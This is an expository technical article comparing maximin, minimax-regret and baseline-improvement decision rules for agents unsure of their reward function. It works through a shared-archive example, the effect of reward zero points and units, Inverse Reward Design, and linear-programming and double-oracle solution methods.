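# Maximin value, minimax regret and improvement over a baseline: how cautious each makes an agent that is unsure of its reward function

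## One policy, several possible reward functions

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent, whether a person or a program, should act when it lacks some relevant facts. Most of the field deals with uncertainty about the world, such as how fast a machine wears out or how a patient will respond to a drug. A smaller branch deals with uncertainty about the goal. The agent knows what its actions tend to lead to, but not exactly how the people it works for value the results. It has a set of reward functions, each a complete way of scoring actions, and must settle on one way of behaving without knowing which function in the set is the true one.

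An agent could put a probability on each reward function and maximise its average return, but someone has to supply those probabilities, and the resulting policy is only as good as they are. Three other rules don't require probabilities. The agent can maximise its worst-case return (maximin), minimise its worst-case regret (minimax regret), or maximise its worst-case improvement over a baseline policy, such as current practice. Regret is the shortfall from the best return the agent could have achieved had it known the true reward function. Under all three rules the agent plans for the least favourable reward function, yet the resulting behaviour ranges from doing nothing to changing a good deal.

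### States, actions and returns

The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the process is in one of finitely many states and the agent takes an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r assigns a number r(s, a) to taking action a in state s. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its return under r is the expected sum of the discounted rewards.

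To compare one policy across many reward functions, it helps to separate what the agent does from how anybody scores it. Visitation frequencies do this. For a given policy, f(s, a) records how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are:

$$f(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

Multiply each frequency by the matching reward, add everything up, and the result is the return:

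$$r\cdot f=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

With γ = 0.95 the frequencies always add up to 20, and a policy only determines how those 20 discounted visits divide among the state-action pairs. The discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of transitions into it. Any f that satisfies this condition belongs to some policy, and dividing f(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes a there. So f can stand for the policy itself. The possible f do not depend on the reward function, and for a fixed f the return is linear in r, which makes it practical to search a whole set of reward functions for the worst one.

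### Where the candidates come from

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) gives three reasons why people struggle to write down a reward function. They have to turn likes and dislikes into exact numbers. They have to do this for every state-action pair, and even a toy problem about sharing three units of computing resource between two servers has 900 pairs. They also tend to confuse the reward of being in a state with the value of what that state makes reachable later.

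A designer may therefore specify a set of possible reward functions instead of a single one. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, define an imprecise-reward MDP as an ordinary MDP in which a set ℛ replaces the reward function. This candidate set contains the reward functions that might be the true one, given what the designer knows. An expert may state bounds, for instance that r(s, a) lies between 2 and 5. A user may compare two policies, and preferring the first means that r·f₁ is at least r·f₂. An observer may watch somebody act and assume that the behaviour is optimal, which means that r·f for the observed policy is at least r·g for every other policy g. All of these constraints are linear inequalities in r, so together they define a flat-sided region of possible reward functions. The assumption that observed behaviour is optimal is the least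 reliable. If the person being watched makes mistakes, the true function may fall outside the region, and then none of the three decision rules guarantees anything.

The region can also shrink as people answer questions. Regan and Boutilier used questions of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", each of which cuts one interval in half. On twenty random problems with ten states and five actions (fifty unknown rewards), their best method needed fewer than 100 questions on average to reach a provably optimal policy. About 68% of the original uncertainty, measured as the total width of the intervals, remained at the end, so finding an optimal policy can take much less information than learning the reward function.

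### The three rules

Write F for the set of achievable visitation frequencies. The maximin value is the highest return that the agent can guarantee whichever candidate is true:

$$\max_{f\in F}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\; r\cdot f$$

For each policy, find the candidate under which it earns least, then take the policy whose least is greatest.

For the second rule, let g range over the same policies as f. The regret of f under r is the return of the best policy for r minus the return of f under that same r. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve:

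$$\min_{f\in F}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\Bigl(\max_{g\in F}\; r\cdot g\;-\;r\cdot f\Bigr)$$

*Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, an overview of the field, describes the comparison policy as the best one in hindsight. This hindsight is hypothetical because the agent may never learn which candidate reward function was true, and "regret" here does not refer to a feeling.

The third rule needs a baseline policy with frequencies f_b:

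$$\max_{f\in F}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\bigl(r\cdot f-r\cdot f_b\bigr)$$

The same r appears in both terms, so the chosen policy and the baseline are always evaluated under the same candidate reward function. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, wrote this formula for the case where the agent knows the rewards but is unsure of the dynamics. They note that the maximum is never negative, because the baseline is one of the available policies and scores zero against itself.

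All three rules maximise the worst case of r·f minus a benchmark, once the sign of the regret formula is flipped. The benchmark is zero for maximin, the best achievable return under r for regret, and the baseline's return under r for improvement. Maximin guarantees a minimum return. Minimax regret guarantees that no other policy could outdo the chosen one by more than δ, but the return can still be terrible if every policy does terribly under the true candidate. The improvement rule guarantees a minimum gain over the baseline, which is a weak guarantee if the baseline is bad.

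### Wald's rule and Savage's

The worst-case rule comes from Abraham Wald, a statistician who from 1939 treated statistical problems as decisions about what to do. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces how Wald came to see the statistician as a player in a two-person game against Nature, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if Nature wanted to hurt people, at least when no probabilities are available, though he did not believe that it did.

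Wald stated the rule in terms of negative income, which amounts to maximising the worst-case return. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished this from regret when he reviewed Wald's 1950 book. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), he argued for using regret with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one costs 1 either way. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 through injury if it isn't. To maximise the worst-case return, the owner must throw the ladder away, and no inspection that might be mistaken can change this. Savage thought it absurd that evidence should make no difference. Discarding a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and using a defective one has a regret of 9. A good inspection makes both errors rarer, which lowers the worst-case regret, so it is worth having.

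Savage proposed the regret rule but never fully recommended it. He wrote "loss" instead of "regret", which he found too emotional. In the same book he argued that a person's own judgements already supply probabilities, and he called the minimax rule "at best a rule of thumb". He thought better of it for groups, such as a jury, whose members must act together despite holding different opinions, because it minimises the greatest offence to anyone's opinion. He later gave up on the rule. Giocoli reports that by 1961 he regarded the minimax theory of statistics as an acknowledged failure, and his 1972 preface lists minimax rules among the field's ill-founded devices. His main objection, that people's judgements already supply probabilities, has less force where nobody can defend a set of probabilities.

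Savage applied regret to uncertainty about facts of the world. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty (2012)* describes its use for imprecisely specified utility functions as a much later development. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs (2012)* credits Xu and Mannor, and Regan and Boutilier, with extending it to MDPs with imprecise rewards. The definition has stayed the same since then, and *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies (2026)* applies it to candidate MDPs that may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards.

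### A shared archive

Suppose an agent manages a digital archive that several people own together. Their instructions could mean that they want the archive in good order, that they want things to be easy to find, or that they care above all about preservation, in which case every change does some harm. The agent can leave the archive alone, keep running the tidying routine it inherited, or adopt a moderate or an ambitious reorganisation plan. Each number below is a return, with visitation frequencies and rewards already multiplied out.

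| Policy | Order | Ease of finding | Preservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Current routine | 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Moderate plan | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Ambitious plan | 10 | 2 | −8 |

The status quo is what happens if the agent changes nothing, which here is the first row. The baseline is the current routine, in the second row. The two often coincide in practice, but the distinction matters a good deal for the third rule.

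If the agent must pick one row, it does nothing under maximin and picks the moderate plan under both minimax regret and worst-case improvement over the current routine. If it may also randomize between rows, it still does nothing under maximin, but under the other two rules it does best with a mixture that gives the moderate plan most of the probability. Maximin's result depends on the table giving "do nothing" a return of 0 under every candidate reward function, and whoever wrote down the candidates chose that value.

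### What counts as conservative

Regan and Boutilier describe maximin policies as conservative because the agent optimises against the worst realisation of the reward. This explains how the rule works but doesn't measure how cautious its choices are. Conservatism can be checked if it is defined as how readily an agent following the rule gives up likely benefit by staying with the status quo, imitating a baseline or hedging.

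The crudest check of caution is whether a rule chooses the status quo. Of the three rules, only maximin does so in the archive example. That alone doesn't show much, because leaving things alone is sometimes best. If the owners care most about preservation, the agent gives up nothing by staying idle.

A second check therefore measures how much return the choice forgoes under the true candidate. If the owners wanted things to be easy to find, doing nothing forgoes 5 and the moderate plan forgoes nothing. Outside a simulation nobody knows the true candidate, so the check has to use a typical one, and people can disagree about what is typical. Under an equal-weight average of the three readings, the moderate plan returns about 3.3, the highest of the four options, and doing nothing returns 0, so doing nothing forgoes about 3.3. Someone who thinks preservation is by far the most likely reading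 would calculate a smaller loss, or none.

Caution can take the form of inaction, imitation or hedging. Inaction is the easiest to notice. Imitation is easier to miss because the agent stays active while taking no risks relative to current practice. An agent that hedges chooses a policy that does tolerably under many candidate reward functions, and it may randomize. Petrik and colleagues construct a case in which no deterministic policy guarantees any improvement over the baseline, but a fair coin toss between two actions guarantees an improvement of one half.

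These checks matter because the rules have no fixed order of caution. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, study who should receive a treatment such as job training when hidden factors influenced who received it in the past. They assume the goal is known and the effects of treatment are uncertain, but two of their rules have the same form as the first and third rules above. The worst-case welfare rule treats a person if the worst plausible outcome with treatment is better than the worst plausible outcome without it. The worst-case improvement rule, with "treat nobody" as the baseline, requires the worst plausible outcome with treatment to be better than the best plausible outcome without it. The improvement rule therefore stays with the baseline whenever the sign of the effect is in doubt, so it is the more conservative of the two here, although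 it was the less conservative in the archive example. They contrast it with a rule from Pu and Zhang that allows treatment in doubtful cases if the possible benefit is larger than the possible harm. When the only options are to treat or not, that rule minimises worst-case regret.

Guarding against the worst case can also mean doing more. When Jin and colleagues reanalysed data from Head Start, an American preschool programme, a standard method that ignored hidden factors produced a policy of enrolling no children. Their robust method produced a policy that gave priority to children from lower-income families whose mothers had less education.

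## Setting the zero and the unit of each candidate reward

The archive table required a choice of unit as well as a zero, and in it one point of preservation equals one point of order. Neither choice affects how the owners would rank the four policies if they knew which reading was right, but each can change what the agent does when it doesn't know.

### Adding 9 to one column

Adding 9 to every return in the preservation column doesn't change the ranking of policies under that reward or the differences between their returns.

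| Policy | Order | Ease of finding | Preservation + 9 | Worst return before | Worst return now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Current routine | 3 | 1 | 6 | −3 | 1 |
| Moderate plan | 6 | 5 | 8 | −1 | 5 |
| Ambitious plan | 10 | 2 | 1 | −8 | 1 |

Under maximin, the agent now chooses the moderate plan, which guarantees 5, instead of doing nothing. Its choice under minimax regret stays the same. Every return for preservation rises by 9, including the best, which goes from 0 to 9, so the moderate plan's regrets are still 4, 0 and 1, and its worst regret is still the lowest of the four. Worst-case improvement doesn't change either, because the current routine also gains 9 and the moderate plan still beats it by 3, 4 and 2.

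A much smaller constant would be enough. If the agent must pick one row, any constant above 1 makes it choose the moderate plan. If it may randomize, a positive constant c makes it choose that plan with probability c/6, which reaches 1 at c = 6.

The original choice was this delicate because every return in the preservation column was 0 or lower and every return elsewhere was 0 or higher. Preservation was the worst case whatever the agent did, so the other two readings had no influence. Puppe and Schlag (2006) examine such cases in general in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. When every possible payoff in one state of the world is lower than every possible payoff in another, an agent following maximin compares its options only by their payoffs in the low state. A rule that ignores the low state and maximises the worst payoff in the remaining states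 then also satisfies the usual axioms for maximin, so those axioms no longer single out maximin.

Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, write both maximin and minimax regret as a game against Nature, whose payoff is the rule's benchmark minus the decision-maker's expected payoff. The decision-maker can't influence the benchmark, so once Nature has chosen probabilities for the states, an optimal policy under either rule maximises expected payoff. The benchmark matters only through the probabilities that Nature chooses. Under maximin, Nature can do its worst in the original archive table by putting all the probability on preservation, but with the extra 9 it has to put all of it on ease of finding. Under minimax regret, the least favourable probabilities are 7/11 on order and 4/11 on preservation in both tables.

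### Reward shaping moves the zero

Constants like this can get into a reward function without anyone intending it. Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. In potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

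To see what this does to the return, add up the discounted extra terms along a run that starts in s₀:

$$\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr)+\gamma\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr)+\gamma^2\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr)+\dots$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. In a process that runs forever, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero if the potentials are bounded. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) concludes that the shaped and unshaped returns differ by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. This constant is the initial state's potential. Single steps can still carry a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions, but no policy can raise its total bonus by looping.

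With γ = 0.95, a constant potential of −9 adds 0.45 to every reward. Over twenty discounted visits this adds up to 9, so a designer who shaped only the preservation reading this way would reproduce the table above. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that adding c to every reward equals shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). This equivalence fails in tasks that can end, because a constant bonus per step favours policies that keep the task going and can change which policy is best. The standard remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state.

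Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies of any single reward function, and that no other form of added transition reward does so regardless of the dynamics. The guarantee doesn't extend to maximin on a set of reward functions. If three designers each shape one candidate with a different initial potential, they can change the agent's maximin choice even though each preserves the preferences in their own candidate. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call shaping "k-initial" when the potential equals k in every initial state. If all the candidates share the same k, their values shift by the same amount and the maximin choice stays the same.

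More data may not settle where the zero belongs. Skalse and colleagues point out that expert demonstrations, however many, can't distinguish two reward functions that lead to the same expert behaviour. Comparisons between policies also leave the zero and the unit open, because if r·f₁ is at least r·f₂, it still is after someone adds a constant to r or multiplies r by a positive number. A candidate set built only from such comparisons contains shifted copies of all its members, so every policy has a worst-case return of minus infinity and maximin can't rank the policies. Bounds such as "r(s, a) lies between 2 and 5" solve this, but only if the expert who states them knows what a reward of 0 means.

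### Milnor's column axiom

The mathematician John Milnor made insensitivity to such constants a formal test of decision rules in *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND Corporation memorandum that became a book chapter in 1954. It studies which properties decision rules satisfy when applied to tables with a row for each decision and a column for each state of nature. One property is column linearity, which Maskin (1979) restates in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*: adding the same number to every entry in one column must not change which rows are optimal. A weaker property requires the optimal rows to stay the same only when every entry in the table is multiplied by the same positive number and has the same constant added.

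Minimax regret and the rule that averages the columns with equal weights both satisfy column linearity. Maximin does not, as the archive shows. Worst-case improvement isn't one of the rules in Milnor's framework, but it satisfies column linearity for the same reason as regret, as long as the baseline is a row of the table and any constant added to a column is also added to the baseline's entry.

Milnor also proved that a rule satisfying column linearity must be the equal-weight average if it meets four other conditions. It must rank all rows consistently, rank one row above another when it is better in every column, not depend on how the rows and columns are labelled, and never reverse two rows because another row has been added. The result does not apply to minimax regret, because an added row can change how the existing rows compare. It does not apply to the improvement rule either, because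 that rule gives one row, the baseline, a special role.

People disagree about whether column linearity is worth having. Puppe and Schlag think it has little intuitive appeal and replace it with an independence condition from Herman Chernoff. Under this condition, the agent's ranking of its options shouldn't change if there is some chance that its choice won't count and an outside event will happen instead, the same one whatever it chose. Suppose there is an even chance that another institution takes over the archive before the agent acts, and that the owners would value this at 18 under the preservation reading and at 0 under the others. Every return in the original table is then halved, and the preservation column gains 9. An agent following maximin now commits to the moderate plan, although the takeover doesn't depend on its choice. Maximin satisfies independence only if the outside event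 is worth the same in every state. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) notes the same restriction for maximin expected utility, a related rule that uses a set of probability distributions.

Reward functions inferred from choices or demonstrations don't measure how well off the owners are on a common scale. If they did, a column of low returns would describe a situation in which the owners fare badly, and maximin's focus on that column could be reasonable.

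### The reference points in *Inverse Reward Design*

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) met this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, while building an agent that doesn't take its reward function literally. The designer supplies a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward during training. The agent treats the proxy as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment and infers a probability distribution over weights w, where a trajectory ξ with features φ(ξ) earns w·φ(ξ). It then samples some weight vectors as its candidate rewards and follows maximin, planning for the worst of them. They tested the method on small maps with lava the designer had not foreseen.

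They prove that adding a constant vector to all the features in the training environment doesn't affect the inference. Such a shift wouldn't affect the plan of an agent that maximises expected reward either, but it does affect a worst-case plan. Their appendix considers two actions with features φ₁ and φ₂ and subtracts φ₂ from both. Action 2 then scores 0 under every w, and action 1 scores w·(φ₁ − φ₂), which is negative for any w under which action 2 is better. If the sample contains even one such w, the worst score of action 1 is below 0 and the agent takes action 2. Subtracting φ₁ instead would have given action 1 the same advantage. The zero of a feature encoding is usually arbitrary, so they regard this behaviour as clearly undesirable.

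The same method works on the archive. Subtracting one row's returns from every row, column by column, makes that row score 0 throughout. If that row is "do nothing", the moderate plan or the ambitious plan, an agent following maximin then picks it. If it is the current routine, the agent picks something else, because the moderate plan beats the routine under all three readings.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards are relative and that each candidate's score needs something to subtract from it. They tried three reference points:

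- **The initial state.** The designer sets its features to zero. The agent then stays where it is, or tries to, when the sampled rewards disagree strongly.
- **Training feature counts.** The zero is the average of the features that an agent would see while optimising the proxy in the training environment. When in doubt, the agent tries to match them.
- **Other trajectories.** The planner subtracts $c_i=\log\int \exp(w_i\cdot\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$ from the score under each sampled w_i, which favours trajectories that compare well with the alternatives under all the weights.

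The initial state and the training counts both serve as baselines for the improvement rule. The initial state is close to inaction, and the training counts are a record of past behaviour. The logarithm behaves more like regret, since the log of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum. For the archive's four rows it is 10.02, 5.07 and 0.35, compared with best returns of 10, 5 and 0.

In an internal comparison before their main experiment, the training feature counts worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between training and test maps, which usually gave the agent a route like those available in training, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. Whether the planner picked the worst weights once for the whole trajectory or again at each step made a bigger difference. Picking again at each step is more conservative, and it was also much more robust, perhaps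 only because the sample was small. It works if the sample contains, for each type of terrain, some weight vector that is bad for that type, rather than a single vector that is bad for all of them.

### Giving the baseline the same value everywhere

Suppose the designer chooses the constants so that the baseline policy earns the same return M under every candidate. The maximin problem becomes

$$\max_{f}\min_{r}\bigl(r\cdot f-r\cdot f_b+M\bigr)=M+\max_{f}\min_{r}\bigl(r\cdot f-r\cdot f_b\bigr)$$

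M doesn't depend on the policy, so the agent picks exactly the policy it would pick under worst-case improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use a candidate set of this kind in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy in a way that leaves the agent with a lower true return than a given reference policy. Over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, their candidates all have the same correlation with the proxy, the same mean M and the same standard deviation V. They remark that fixing M and V loses no generality. The particular values don't matter, because a constant and a factor that all candidates share affect no choice, but it matters a great deal that the candidates share them. Because the reference policy earns M under every candidate, Liu and colleagues can prove that the worst-case return,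 with M = 0 and V = 1, is a lower bound on the true improvement over the reference policy. The proof covers policies that take only state-action pairs the reference policy also takes.

Shaping can do the same. If the designer uses the baseline's expected return from each state as the potential, the shaped return of any policy is its improvement over the baseline. If the potential is the best achievable return from each state, the shaped return is minus the regret. Puppe and Schlag also discuss setting the zero at the worst available option in each state, and call the resulting rule maximin joy. An agent following it also picks the moderate plan in the archive.

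In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000) prove that minimax regret can produce any pattern of choices that maximin can, given another table of values, and vice versa. A pattern here specifies what the agent would do for every set of states it might consider possible. Somebody who saw only the choices therefore could not tell which rule produced them. To predict an agent's choices from its rule, one also needs the zero and the unit of each candidate reward.

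### Choosing the unit

Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change the regret, but rescaling the function does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves in a lemma that multiplying a reward function by a positive number multiplies the best achievable return by the same number. The chosen policy's return is multiplied by that number too, and so is the regret.

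Dividing the archive's original preservation column by ten gives 0, −0.3, −0.1 and −0.8, and reduces the ambitious plan's regret under preservation from 8 to 0.8. That plan's worst regret is now 3, under ease of finding, which is lower than the moderate plan's 4, so among unmixed plans the agent switches to the ambitious one. If we multiply the original preservation column by k, the agent picks the ambitious plan for k below 1/2 and the moderate plan for k between 1/2 and 10, and does nothing for k above 10. Changing only the unit of one candidate reward can therefore move an agent that minimises its worst-case regret from the boldest option to inaction.

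Worst-case improvement depends less visibly on the unit. Rescaling an improvement doesn't change its sign, and only the moderate plan beats the current routine under all three readings, so the agent picks it for every k. If the agent may randomize, the unit does affect its choice. Dividing preservation by ten lowers the moderate plan's probability from 6/7 to about 0.54, and the remaining probability goes to doing nothing.

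A designer can try to remove this dependence by normalising each candidate. Unit-range normalisation divides the regret by the gap between the best and the worst policy for that candidate, as *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does to compare results across test environments. The gaps in the archive are 10, 5 and 8, so the worst regret becomes 0.4 for the moderate plan, 0.8 for the routine, and 1 for both doing nothing and the ambitious plan. Dividing preservation by ten would now have no effect, because its gap would shrink by the same factor. If the designer also puts the zero at the worst policy, every candidate runs from 0 to 1, and maximin and minimax regret make the same choice. The method assumes that going from the worst policy to the best matters equally under every candidate, even if the owners would barely notice the difference under one of them. The gap also depends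 on the worst policy available, which may be one that nobody would choose.

Unit-norm normalisation divides a reward function by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result therefore depends on where the zero is set. Adding 9 to the preservation column raises its length from 8.6 to 13.5, which cuts the weight of that reading by more than a third. Subtracting the mean first and dividing by the standard deviation avoids this, but a designer must then decide how much weight to give each state-action pair. Equal weighting gives weight to situations that no sensible policy reaches. Liu and colleagues weight each pair by how often the reference policy visits it, so a candidate that hardly varies along that policy's usual path gets a large multiplier.

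Relative regret divides the regret by the best achievable return. It ranks policies in the same order as the competitive ratio that Brafman and Tennenholtz study, which is the best value divided by the chosen one. They assume that all values are above 0, but in the archive example the best return under preservation is 0, so relative regret is undefined. Even where it is defined, it depends on the constants added to each reward. If we add 100 to the returns under ease of finding and under preservation, the ambitious plan's worst relative regret is 8/100 and the moderate plan's is 4/10, so the agent switches to the ambitious plan although no ordinary regret has changed. Relative regret makes sense where zero has its own meaning, such as no profit.

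All of these methods set how much a gain under one reading should count against a loss under another. The preferences within each reading don't determine this, so the designer has to choose it.

Duplicating a reading can change the choice under averaging, but not under the worst-case rules (maximin, regret and improvement), because a duplicate column adds no new worst case. If the order reading is split into three identical readings, perhaps because three owners worded it differently, the equal-weight average switches from the moderate plan to the ambitious one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, doubts that the worst-case rules' invariance to duplicates is much of an advantage. He proves that no rule can be unaffected by such splitting and also satisfy four other plausible conditions. Maximin, for instance, violates the condition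 that an option must be preferred if it is never worse and sometimes better.

The table shows whether the agent's choice is certain to stay the same under each change.

| Rule | Add a constant under one candidate | Multiply one candidate by a positive factor | Duplicate a candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximin | No | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worst-case improvement | Yes | No | Yes |
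| Unit-range regret | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relative regret | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal-weight average | Yes | No | No |

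## Maximising the worst-case return

Once a designer has set the zero and the unit of every candidate, an agent can find its maximin policy with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. If there are finitely many candidates r₁, …, r_k, the program needs only one variable besides f, the guaranteed return z. The agent maximises z subject to z ≤ rᵢ·f for every i.

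In the archive, f is a set of probabilities for the four rows. Writing R, M and A for the probabilities of the current routine, the moderate plan and the ambitious plan, the three conditions are

$$z\le 3R+6M+10A,\qquad z\le R+5M+2A,\qquad z\le -3R-M-8A$$

The last condition, which comes from the preservation reading, keeps z at or below 0, and z reaches 0 only if R, M and A are all 0, so the agent does nothing.

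### A linear program for a region of rewards

A flat-sided region contains infinitely many reward functions, so the agent can't write one condition for each. Regan and Boutilier describe the region as Cr ≤ d, where each row is one inequality that the designer knows to hold. For a fixed f, imagine an adversary who picks the r in this region that makes r·f smallest. To limit what the adversary can achieve, attach a price y_j ≥ 0 to each inequality and choose the prices so that Cᵀy = −f. Then for every r in the region,

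$$r\cdot f=-\,y\cdot(Cr)\;\ge\;-\,d\cdot y$$

because Cr is at most d and the prices aren't negative. The agent is therefore certain of a return of at least −d·y. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best prices make this bound equal to the worst-case return, so the agent can choose its policy and the prices together:

$$\max_{f\in F,\;y\ge 0}\;-\,d\cdot y\quad\text{subject to}\quad C^{\top}y+f=0$$

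For small changes, tightening inequality j by one unit raises the guaranteed return by y_j, so the values of y_j show which piece of extra knowledge would help most.

### The double-oracle method

Solving the problem directly becomes slow when there are many states or many candidates. In *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), McMahan, Gordon and Blum planned a robot's route past sensors it could not detect. The robot knew where an opponent might have placed the sensors, and each possible placement gave one candidate cost function. They treated this as a game in which the robot picks a policy and the opponent picks a placement, and solved it without writing it out in full.

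Their double-oracle method keeps a short list of policies and a short list of candidate reward functions. Each round, it solves the game restricted to these lists, which gives a mixture of policies for the agent and a mixture of reward functions for its opponent. It then finds the best policy against the opponent's mixture, which is ordinary planning because a weighted average of reward functions is itself a reward function. It also finds the worst candidate for the agent's mixture, and adds the policy and the candidate to their lists. The best policy's return against the opponent's mixture is an upper limit on what the agent can guarantee, and the agent can already guarantee its mixture's return under the worst candidate. The method stops when these two returns are equal.

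On the archive this takes three rounds, starting from the ambitious plan and the order reading:

| Round | Policies on the list | Adversary's choice | Nobody can guarantee more than | The agent can guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ambitious plan | Order | 10 | −8 |
| 2 | Ambitious plan | Preservation | 0 | −8 |
| 3 | Ambitious plan, do nothing | Preservation | 0 | 0 |

The moderate plan, the current routine and the ease-of-finding reading never enter the lists. McMahan and colleagues saved time in the same way, because most routes and sensor placements never mattered. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, their method took 18.3 seconds and the full linear program took 8,713. The linear program's solver was short of memory on that map, which exaggerates the gap, but on the smallest map the times were still 1.9 and 56.8 seconds. This speed is not guaranteed. *Exponential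 Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) constructs games in which the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of states if the method breaks ties unluckily.

The robot's best plan was a random choice among several routes, because an opponent could have covered any single route. An agent can randomise state by state instead of drawing its whole plan in advance, because every mixture of deterministic policies has the same visitation frequencies as some policy that randomises this way. The method assumes that the agent learns nothing about the true costs while it acts. If it could observe them, it would have to plan what to find out, which is a much harder problem.

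*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for policies too large for a linear program, such as neural networks. The method alternates between two kinds of small steps. The first changes the reward parameters to lower the current policy's score, while keeping them within a chosen distance of a best guess. The second improves the policy under those new parameters. The method converges to a point where no small change helps, which may not be the best policy overall. The chosen distance sets how cautious the agent is. Methods that train language models against the worst of several learned rewards belong to the same family.

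### Upper bounds never matter

The simplest candidate sets come from separate bounds on each reward, l(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) ≤ u(s, a). Visitation frequencies are never negative, so whatever the policy, the adversary does the most damage by setting every reward to its lower bound:

$$\max_{f\in F}\;\min_{l\le r\le u}\;r\cdot f\;=\;\max_{f\in F}\;l\cdot f$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary planning problem with a known reward function, l, and does not depend on the upper bounds. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state, and one earns exactly 2.1 while the other earns between 2 and 5. The agent takes the first, and would do so even if the second could earn up to 5,000.

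This also affects what the agent can learn from people. If an expert is asked "is r(s, a) at least b?", a yes raises the lower bound and may change the maximin policy, but a no lowers only the upper bound and leaves the policy unchanged. In Regan and Boutilier's random test problems, which used separate bounds, maximin policies were much quicker to compute than minimax-regret policies but lost considerably more return under the true reward function.

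Upper bounds do matter when an inequality links several rewards. If an expert says that two rewards sum to at least 6, an upper bound of 2 on one means the other is at least 4.

Separate bounds don't always make the agent cautious. Suppose the designer has a best guess for every reward and allows an error of up to α either way. The worst case then lowers every reward by α, which lowers every policy's return by 20α when γ = 0.95. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the agent acts as it would if it trusted the best guess. With separate bounds, its caution comes from differences in how uncertain the rewards are.

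The shape of the set matters as well. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, study sets in which the errors share a budget, so that a large error in one reward leaves less room for errors elsewhere. If the squared errors may sum to at most α², the worst-case return of a policy is

$$r_0\cdot f-\alpha\,\lVert f\rVert_2$$

where r₀ is the best guess and ‖f‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared visitation frequencies. The second term is largest for a policy that keeps repeating a few actions, because the adversary can spend the whole budget on those. The agent responds by spreading its visits over more states and actions. Here the rule leads to hedging, and there need be no preference for inaction at all.

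### When the agent leaves the status quo

In many applications the designer gives the status quo a return of 0 under every candidate reward function, so the agent can guarantee a return of 0 by changing nothing. It leaves the status quo only if some policy, possibly a randomised one, earns more than 0 under every candidate. A policy that earns a high return under 99 candidates but slightly less than 0 under the hundredth does not qualify by itself.

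A task that could lose may still qualify as part of a mixture. Suppose the archive's agent could either sort the files or build an index. Sorting returns 3 if the owners want order and −1 if they want things to be easy to find, while indexing returns −1 and 3 in the same two cases. Either task alone could lose 1, but tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected return of 1 in both cases. An agent whose only options are these two tasks and idleness would therefore toss the coin.

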